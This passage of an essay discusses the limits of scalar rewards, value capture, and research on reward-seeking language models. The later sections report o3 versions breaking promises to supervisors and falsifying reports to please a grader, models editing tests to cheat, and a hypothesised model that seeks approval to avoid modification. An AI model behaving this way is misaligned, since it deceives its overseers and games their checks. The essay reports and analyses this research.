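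A developer could reasonably prefer B to a dangerous answer or a flat refusal. Rating each reply by the lower of its two scores selects B and still gives each reply a single number. The problem is therefore the weighted sum, not the use of one number. *Ultima IV* similarly requires a high score in every virtue.

A policy can also choose between A and C by coin toss. It then averages 5 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, both higher than B's scores. But no user receives a reply that scores 5 on both, because half get a dangerous answer and the rest get no help.

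The order of the calculation therefore matters. If a developer takes the lower score of each reply and then averages over replies, the coin toss gets 0 and B gets 4. If the developer averages first and then takes the lower average, the coin toss gets 5 and beats B.

### When one number can represent a preference

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent someone's preferences, including preferences between gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

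| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them | Having no preference between a candid reply and a gentle one, without finding them equally good |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred | Judging a policy by the lower of its two averages |
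| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of a death, however small, to avoid an inconvenience |

If someone's preferences meet all four conditions, you can give each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. If they break any condition, no such numbers exist.

The coin toss shows why independence matters. If a policy's score is the lower of its two averages, a policy that always gives A scores 0, and so does one that always gives C. Independence requires a coin toss between them to be no better than either, but the coin toss scores 5. No reward for individual replies can reproduce that ranking, because the average reward of a coin toss between two equally good replies equals the reward for each.

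Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that anyone ought to meet these conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on arguments that an agent can be rational without meeting them.

Bowling and colleagues examined an older idea, Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. They asked what else must be true if that reward arrives a little at a time, as an agent acts. The field usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest step and not on its whole history.

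They proved that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal meets the four conditions and a fifth. Under the fifth condition, if the same event happens before either of two possible futures, it may reduce how much better one future is than the other, by a factor between 0 and 1, but it can't reverse which is better. Their result specifies which goals the reward hypothesis covers, but it neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

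### Goals that a reward signal can't express

Suppose a developer wants a two-paragraph answer to contain a warning in exactly one paragraph. The developer then wants a warning in the second paragraph if the first has none, but not if the first already has one. Because the preference about the second paragraph reverses depending on the first, this goal breaks the fifth condition.

Suppose each paragraph's reward depends only on that paragraph. Together, the two acceptable answers include each paragraph once with a warning and once without. So do the two unacceptable answers, one with two warnings and one with none. Both pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the acceptable answers can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

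This adapts an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, though any direction will do. They found an efficient way to construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable behaviour in very small environments, and in nearly every setting they tested, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Precup and Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is Enough*.

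The warning problem disappears if the reward can depend on both paragraphs. Reward models for chatbots usually score the whole answer, so this limitation has little effect on ordinary RLHF.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, when an agent has several rewards, a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the desired order only if that order comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards' averages. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot rank policies by their worst average, give one objective strict priority, or maximise one average while keeping another above a limit.

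They also showed that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, so a developer who knew exactly which policy to aim for could always write a reward for it. But training rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate think the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

A similar limit applies to caution. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard formulas for this kind of caution can't generally be turned into a Markov reward. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where paths branch but never rejoin, so a final reward can depend on the whole path. Writing a reply has this structure, since each new word extends the text so far.

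These theorems therefore allow a developer to give each reply the lower of its helpfulness and safety scores, but they limit what a developer can require of a policy as a whole. For example, "No more than one reply in a thousand may be harmful" is a rule about averages, and no single score for each reply can rank policies by it.

A scalar can represent strict priorities when scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, although Vamplew and colleagues give strict priorities as an example of something it can't represent. The formula 11 × safety + helpfulness always ranks the safer reply first, because one extra point of safety adds 11 and helpfulness can add at most 10. But the formula fails on averages. It gives 118.9 to a policy that averages 9.9 for safety and 10 for helpfulness, and only 110 to a safer policy that averages 10 for safety and 0 for helpfulness.

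Other ways of specifying goals avoid some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them and concludes that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Developers may therefore have a good practical reason to keep a scalar reward, even if it can't express everything they want.

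### Values without a common measure

The example of A, B and C assumed that a developer could score each reply on each value and then find a suitable way to combine the scores. Some philosophers doubt that there is always a right way to combine them. In a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student during the Second World War has to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He may know exactly what each choice would achieve and still not find either one better.

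This doesn't mean that the options are equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains the small improvement test. If the options were equal, any improvement to one should make it better than the other. But the student would probably still be torn if he learned that he could do slightly more for the Free French than he had thought. Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equal.

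The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par". She also argues that one thing can be greater than another only in some respect. A stick can be longer than a billiard ball, for example, but it can't simply be greater. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) connects her work to the completeness condition. A developer who writes a scalar reward has to assume that every pair of outcomes is comparable.

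A reward model can create a preference that the rater never had. Suppose a bereaved user asks whether doctors could have saved her father. A rater is torn between a candid reply and a gentle one, and picks each half the time. The developer then improves the candid reply slightly. The rater picks the improved version over the original 75% of the time, but still picks it over the gentle reply only half the time.

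Bradley–Terry scores can't fit all three results. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit puts the improved candid reply about 0.34 above the gentle one, although the rater had no preference between them. If the starting policy produces both replies equally often and the KL penalty strength is 0.1, training makes the improved candid reply about 30 times as likely as the gentle one.

Economists' standard reply is that people's choices reveal their preferences. If the student joins the Free French, he must have preferred to. A chatbot likewise has to say something, and any answer will put one value ahead of another in that case. On this view, refusing to rank the options just leaves the ranking implicit in the choice.

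This argument is right about the need to choose, but a choice doesn't show that the chosen option was better, since the student could have tossed a coin. As Wang points out, the theory of revealed preference assumes completeness, so it can't be evidence that people's preferences are complete. Repeated choices can even suggest that they aren't, as when the rater remains evenly split after one of the replies improves.

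Wang mentions a minority view that choices are never hard in this way. On this view, one option is always better or the two are equal, and people just can't tell which. If so, a reward model's answer might be wrong, but a right answer would exist.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a middle position. They think learning a reward from people's choices suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale, as a household might when deciding how much to spend on heating. For a general assistant, they would replace the user's preferences with standards that suit the assistant's role, which the people affected would negotiate.

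### What a ranking leaves out

Ranking acts doesn't require a common measure of the values behind them. Someone who ranks B first, A second and C third could score them 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. Both sets give the same order, and neither can be used to work out how much safety a point of helpfulness is worth. The lower-of-two rule has no such exchange rate. Starting from B's scores of 4 and 4, no increase in helpfulness can make up for even a small loss of safety.

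Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers also represent preferences between gambles. If B is exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, its number must be 70% of the way from C's to A's. This shows what risks someone would accept, but not that the options contain different amounts of some single good.

A single number also doesn't record what was lost. The lower-of-two rule gives B a score of 4, and it would give 4 to a reply that scored 4 for helpfulness and 9 for safety. A developer who sees only the 4 can't tell whether the reply was unhelpful, unsafe or both. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks that combine helpfulness and safety. A single score also omits the moral remainder, as a karma total does.

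Preference data also leaves out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. If two groups disagree about free speech, a ranking shows only that they order the options differently, not the arguments that might change someone's mind.

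Decision-makers can keep this information if they delay combining the scores. Wang describes research on how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs across longer distances helps very sick patients in areas with few donors, but the longer journeys can damage the organs. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and separately reported total deaths, differences in access between regions, and distance travelled. They discarded any rule that another beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

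When a liver arrives, each rule still ranks the patients, often by a single number. But the people choosing the rule can see how many deaths they would accept in exchange for fairer access.

Listing the options that survive doesn't show which choices among them are hard. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both remain on the list, because the cake is better for someone who wants cake, yet nobody would find it hard to choose between them. Wang argues that agents built as optimisers can't distinguish this easy choice from the student's dilemma. He treats advanced language models separately because they can discuss several values and say that a choice is hard.

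### Where separate scores become one again

AI developers have tried several ways to stop one value from overwhelming another. Most of these methods keep the values separate at first and combine them later.

In Safe RLHF, a method Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then train the policy to maximize average reward while keeping average cost within a limit.

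The algorithm needs one number for each reply to adjust the policy, so it uses the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ rises when the policy's average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose the cost of a reply is 4 minus its safety score, and the average cost must not exceed 0.

| Weight on cost (λ) | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
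| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

B never gets the highest combined score, because that score is still a weighted sum, though its weights now change during training. The policy can do best by giving A 60% of the time and C 40%. Its average safety is then 4, which meets the limit, and its average helpfulness is 6. Three in five users get the dangerous reply, but the very safe replies to the other two offset it in the safety average.

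Real policies choose among far more than three replies, and a KL penalty would also affect the result. But developers could prevent this particular failure by giving no credit for safety beyond the limit. C's cost would then be 0 instead of −6, so the policy could no longer use it to offset A. B would have the highest combined score whenever λ was above 1.5.

An adjustable weight does have an advantage over a fixed one. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If an agent puts any fixed positive weight on the task, a valuable enough task makes it break the rule almost every time, even in situations where people never reward doing so. An absolute ban prevents this, but can lead to bad outcomes if the rule is mistaken.

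Rubrics split a judgement into a list of criteria. A grader, often another language model, marks a reply on each one, and developers commonly add up the marks. Suppose a medical rubric awards 5 points for the correct dose and 2 points each for clarity, kindness and brevity. A clear, kind and brief reply with the wrong dose gets 6 points, while a reply that has only the correct dose gets 5. A rule that any reply with the wrong dose scores 0 would fix this and still produce one number. Developers can save the separate marks to see what went wrong, but if training uses only the total, it treats two replies with the same total as equally good.

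Written principles can avoid numbers for longer. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced an October revision that organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and models have to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

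Unlike a weight, a document like this can explain why a value matters, but it doesn't rank replies until somebody applies it. If developers have a judge compare replies using the document and then train on the results, the judge's verdicts become preference scores. If the judge grades each reply, the grade is already a single number. A model could instead reason from the principles while writing an answer, without scoring anything, but its earlier training would still have influenced how it weighs them.

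OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models the reasons behind its principles. If these work, a model might handle a conflict its developers never foresaw, though the training may well still rely on a scalar score.

Edelman and colleagues doubt that plain text is enough, since vague principles can fail in new situations. For example, an AI moderator might apply a rule against slurs to members of a minority who are reclaiming one. Edelman's group proposes representing values in a more structured way, including how values support one another, but acknowledges that this is still mostly theoretical.

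### What happens to the dilemma

The complaint that scoring flattens dilemmas applies more narrowly to reward models than critics of karma systems might expect. A single number can favour a compromise between two values if the formula doesn't let a high score on one make up for a disastrous score on the other, as a weighted sum can. But the number can't show which value lost out or why, so developers who keep only the final score lose that information.

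A reward model also usually scores a piece of text, whereas a karma system scores an act. *Fallout 3*, for example, attaches points to persuading the residents of Tenpenny Tower to let the ghouls in. If someone asks a chatbot whether to join a war or care for a parent, the highest-scoring reply could explain why the choice is hard and recommend neither. A single score can therefore reward a model for describing a dilemma fully.

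Current models rarely did this fully in a test by Bao and colleagues, who wrote 91 prompts in which values conflicted, people could legitimately disagree or important information was missing. They gave the prompts to four models and checked whether each reply recognised the problem and dealt with it suitably. Of the 364 replies, 13.7% did so fully and 27.2% did so at least in part. The test was small and its prompts were artificial. It also didn't compare training methods, so it can't show that scalar rewards caused the failures.

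An agent that acts for its user has less room for nuance. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI agent to send the board an urgent briefing about a leak of patient records, and a complete briefing would have to include private details. The agent can ask for permission or leave the details out, but if it has to act immediately, it must give up completeness or privacy. A reward for the finished task would record its decision as one number, as karma does.

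## Value capture and reward-seeking: when the score becomes the aim

A score can change what the person reading it wants. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a couple who went on a long European holiday with a relative of his. They wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. But the Fitbit gave them a clear number for steps, and they had none for friendship.

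Sicart similarly worries that players who can read "good" off a morality meter have less reason to work out what is good. His worry depends on players seeing the score and having views of their own that it might displace. It isn't obvious that an AI model in training meets both conditions.

### How a metric takes over

In Nguyen's definition, value capture starts with an agent whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one. That version comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant area, without the agent adapting it. Someone who learns to love jazz from a friend also starts with borrowed values, but usually develops their own taste.

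His main example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking existed, applicants read about schools, visited them and had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate law or on serving poor communities nearby. The ranking depends mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. Schools that put their effort elsewhere fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most gave up their distinctive missions.

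Nguyen treats the schools and the applicants differently. An administrator who chases a higher rank to keep donations coming in may still believe in the old mission, so the problem there could be bad incentives. Many applicants, however, assumed that the school at the top of the list was the best and that they should go there, instead of asking what they wanted.

People can also use a metric and still decide for themselves how much it matters. Someone who feels stiff after too much time at a laptop might aim for a daily step count, then ask after a few months whether they feel better, and keep or drop the target. An applicant who hopes to work on immigration reform might want the influence of a highly ranked school but still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better. Nguyen doesn't count either case as value capture, because each person uses the metric in pursuit of a richer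 aim.

What he calls application capture is harder to notice. Suppose an academic sincerely cares about truth and understanding, but she judges an article's success by its citations and the rank of the journal, and she writes her next article to resemble the ones that did well. She would still describe her values in the same words, but the metrics now determine what counts as living up to them.

The PopMatters critic who always chose Paragon actions in *Mass Effect* did something similar when he let the label settle which action was good.

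### Scores that end with the game

He probably lost little by it, since the game ended. Nguyen's book *The Score*, published in January 2026, is about why scores free players in games but constrain people in institutions. Players take on a game's goal temporarily, for the sake of the activity. Someone who plays cards ruthlessly hasn't decided to treat friends that way, and can play a different game tomorrow. People who need a job or a university place can't stop pursuing an institution's metric so easily.

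Game designers can choose a score because pursuing it is enjoyable. Institutions, as Nguyen argues in the 2024 paper, need measures they can collect reliably and compare across departments, which favours what is easy to count over what suits a particular person.

He illustrates the harm with his own rock climbing. When he tried to work his way up the sport's standard scale of difficulty, he was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and trying to move delicately on them, and came home feeling restored. He could make the change because he noticed how climbing felt under each goal. He objects to value capture mainly because it prevents this kind of adjustment, even when people choose the metric freely.

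Most game scores don't interfere with players' values, because people don't think winning at chess makes them better people. A morality meter is riskier because its score is labeled "good" and "evil". The experiments with *The Great Fire* didn't test whether the meter affected players' values after the game.

### Reward without a reader

In ordinary RLHF, the policy's input never includes its score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent trained on reward will therefore not necessarily seek reward. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and the agent may have no representation of the reward at all.

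In a well-known experiment that fits his argument, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The reward had produced a habit that worked in training rather than a desire for coins or reward.

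Some theorems prove that reinforcement learning eventually finds the policy with the highest reward, but they typically assume that the learner keeps trying every option, which people don't do. Turner, whose view the theorems seem to contradict, replies that if their result held for every learner, people's own learning could force them to become drug addicts. However rewarding a drug may be, it can't reinforce anything in a person who never takes it, and someone who foresees addiction has a reason to refuse.

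Critics reply that a capable policy might learn to work out what will score well and then do it. Training would reinforce this strategy because it earns high scores. Turner's argument doesn't rule that out, but it does mean that researchers can't infer whether a particular model has learned to aim for reward from how it was trained, and have to test for it instead.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

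Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research devised such a test. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever process scores it) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking, such as GPT-4o's flattery, doesn't require such beliefs.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to help its users whenever the grader rewards what users want. To make the two aims conflict, the researchers trained copies of each model on invented memos, news articles and style guides that described what the grader and some other party wanted, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt wouldn't have worked reliably, since a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents didn't describe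 how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

The experiments began with matters of taste in computer code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned from documents that its grader liked double quotes and users liked single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotes 80% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap. If the documents had described only the grader's tastes, a model might have inferred that users shared them and used double quotes for the users' sake.

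The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run without safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in all six possible pairs. With three style choices and two directions for each pair, they needed 36 copies of each version.

Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions of the model, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to its grader, not to authority in general.

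The researchers then tested something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
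|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, showed the same pattern.

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. The lying nearly stopped when it believed the grader wanted honesty. In one response, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail an unfinished task, so it broke the promise.

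These documents showed the model in advance how an option would score, much as the "+15 Good" labels did for players of *The Great Fire*. Most players ignored such a label when it was plainly wrong, but the late version of o3 usually did what it believed its grader wanted.

### How far to trust the result

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly favoured the party each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They also used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose alongside cheating, from 33 to 86 points in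 one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The main finding comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The grader gap clearly rose on two of the four coding tests that the researchers used throughout, and results on the other two were mixed. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers tested intermediate versions, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

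vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3. The developers of this open model published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, supplies the score. The effect didn't appear. That is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup. But it does leave open whether training on scores usually makes models reward-seeking.

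The o3 study is also only indirect evidence about RLHF, since its documents described an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on people's preferences. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues that is closer to RLHF. Marks's team used invented documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then acted on those preferences. Because the team set out to create a model that aims to satisfy reward models, the experiment shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary RLHF produces one.

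Researchers have found signs of the same tendency inside other models. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model distinguishes internally between environments that are easier and harder to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, that models never represent reward, but he needn't hold that view.

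Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current models routinely try to score well in ways nobody intended, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent. A model that cheats on one kind of task may have no general drive to satisfy graders.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread through training even if it has no effect on the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on each action's quality, but a trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer.

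Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers are cheerful but only 20% of the wrong ones are. Half of all its answers are cheerful. If training raises the share of correct answers to 90% and changes nothing else, 74% of answers will be cheerful, although nobody rewarded cheerfulness. Thinking about the grader could spread the same way if it tends to accompany high scores.

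Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 rounds of training all use one environment, training can reinforce a trick that works only there as often as a habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each local trick at most 10 times, but it can still reinforce the general habit 1,000 times.

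An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* gave a similar result. Reasoning about reward could start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency required the variety to increase by roughly the same factor. The argument depends on lessons carrying over between environments, so a model that learns to read one grader gets better at reading others.

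This would be a problem for developers, because varying the training environments is a standard way to correct narrow bad habits. If the coins had appeared all over the level, training would not have taught the agent to run right. Varied training may remove many such habits and still favour reward-seeking, since all the environments reward a high score.

A model might come to aim for something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that seeks its grader's approval to avoid being modified, and so protect some other goal. Their test can't distinguish that model from one that wants approval for its own sake.

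### Whether a model has values to lose

The late version of o3 looks a little like one of Nguyen's law school applicants, because an outside standard largely determined what it did in the promise test. But Nguyen's first condition for value capture is that the agent already has richer values or is developing them.

The o3 figures don't show that training on scores narrowed human-like values the model had picked up from the text it first learned to predict. The early version broke its promise well over 40% of the time before it learned from any documents, so training didn't corrupt an honest agent. Its lower sensitivity to what the grader rewarded doesn't show that it cared about honesty.

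Whether any model has values is disputed, and depends partly on what "value" means. Models have values in the sense of stable tendencies to choose some things over others, but it is much less clear that they do if valuing something also requires reflecting on it or minding when it is lost.

A policy never agrees to its training, but that doesn't rule out value capture. Nguyen counts a brainwashed person as value captured because he is concerned with how poorly the new values fit the person's life. People can discover a poor fit through experiences that the metric leaves out, as Nguyen did when climbing made him miserable. In RLHF, the score is the feedback, so a policy has no separate signal that the score fits it poorly. It is also unclear what a poor fit would mean for a model unless the model has some well-being of its own.

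Value capture harms the person whose values are captured, while reward-seeking is mainly a danger to users and developers, because a model may be honest only while it believes something is grading its honesty. Such a model could also pass the tests meant to catch it.

Sicart's complaint that a score discourages its reader from thinking therefore doesn't apply to ordinary RLHF, because the policy doesn't see the score and doesn't clearly have a view of its own to give up. A related worry is that a model that has learned to anticipate its grader will substitute what the grader will mark as right for what its users and developers want. The o3 experiment suggests that training can strengthen this tendency.

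### The people who read the scores

AI developers and raters have values of their own, and they read scores and use them to make decisions. Nguyen's account of value capture also covers groups. He cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments mostly ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although no reward was attached to it.

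OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts somewhat resembles application capture. The company still wanted a helpful model, but in practice it used the metrics to determine whether the model was good enough. But one decision doesn't show that metrics dominated the company's thinking, and its later promise not to rely on good numbers alone is closer to what Nguyen calls controlled use.

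Leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores, are an obvious place to look for value capture, but a developer's efforts to climb one wouldn't alone prove it. The developer may want a high rank to attract customers, much as law schools wanted to keep their donors. Stronger evidence would be a team that kept treating its rank as the meaning of "better" after learning that the higher-ranked model served users worse, and that had nothing to gain by doing so.

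Value capture would be even harder to detect in raters, because their ratings would be the same with or without it. A contractor who spends a year marking answers by a company's guidelines might come to judge all advice by them, or might forget them at the end of each shift.
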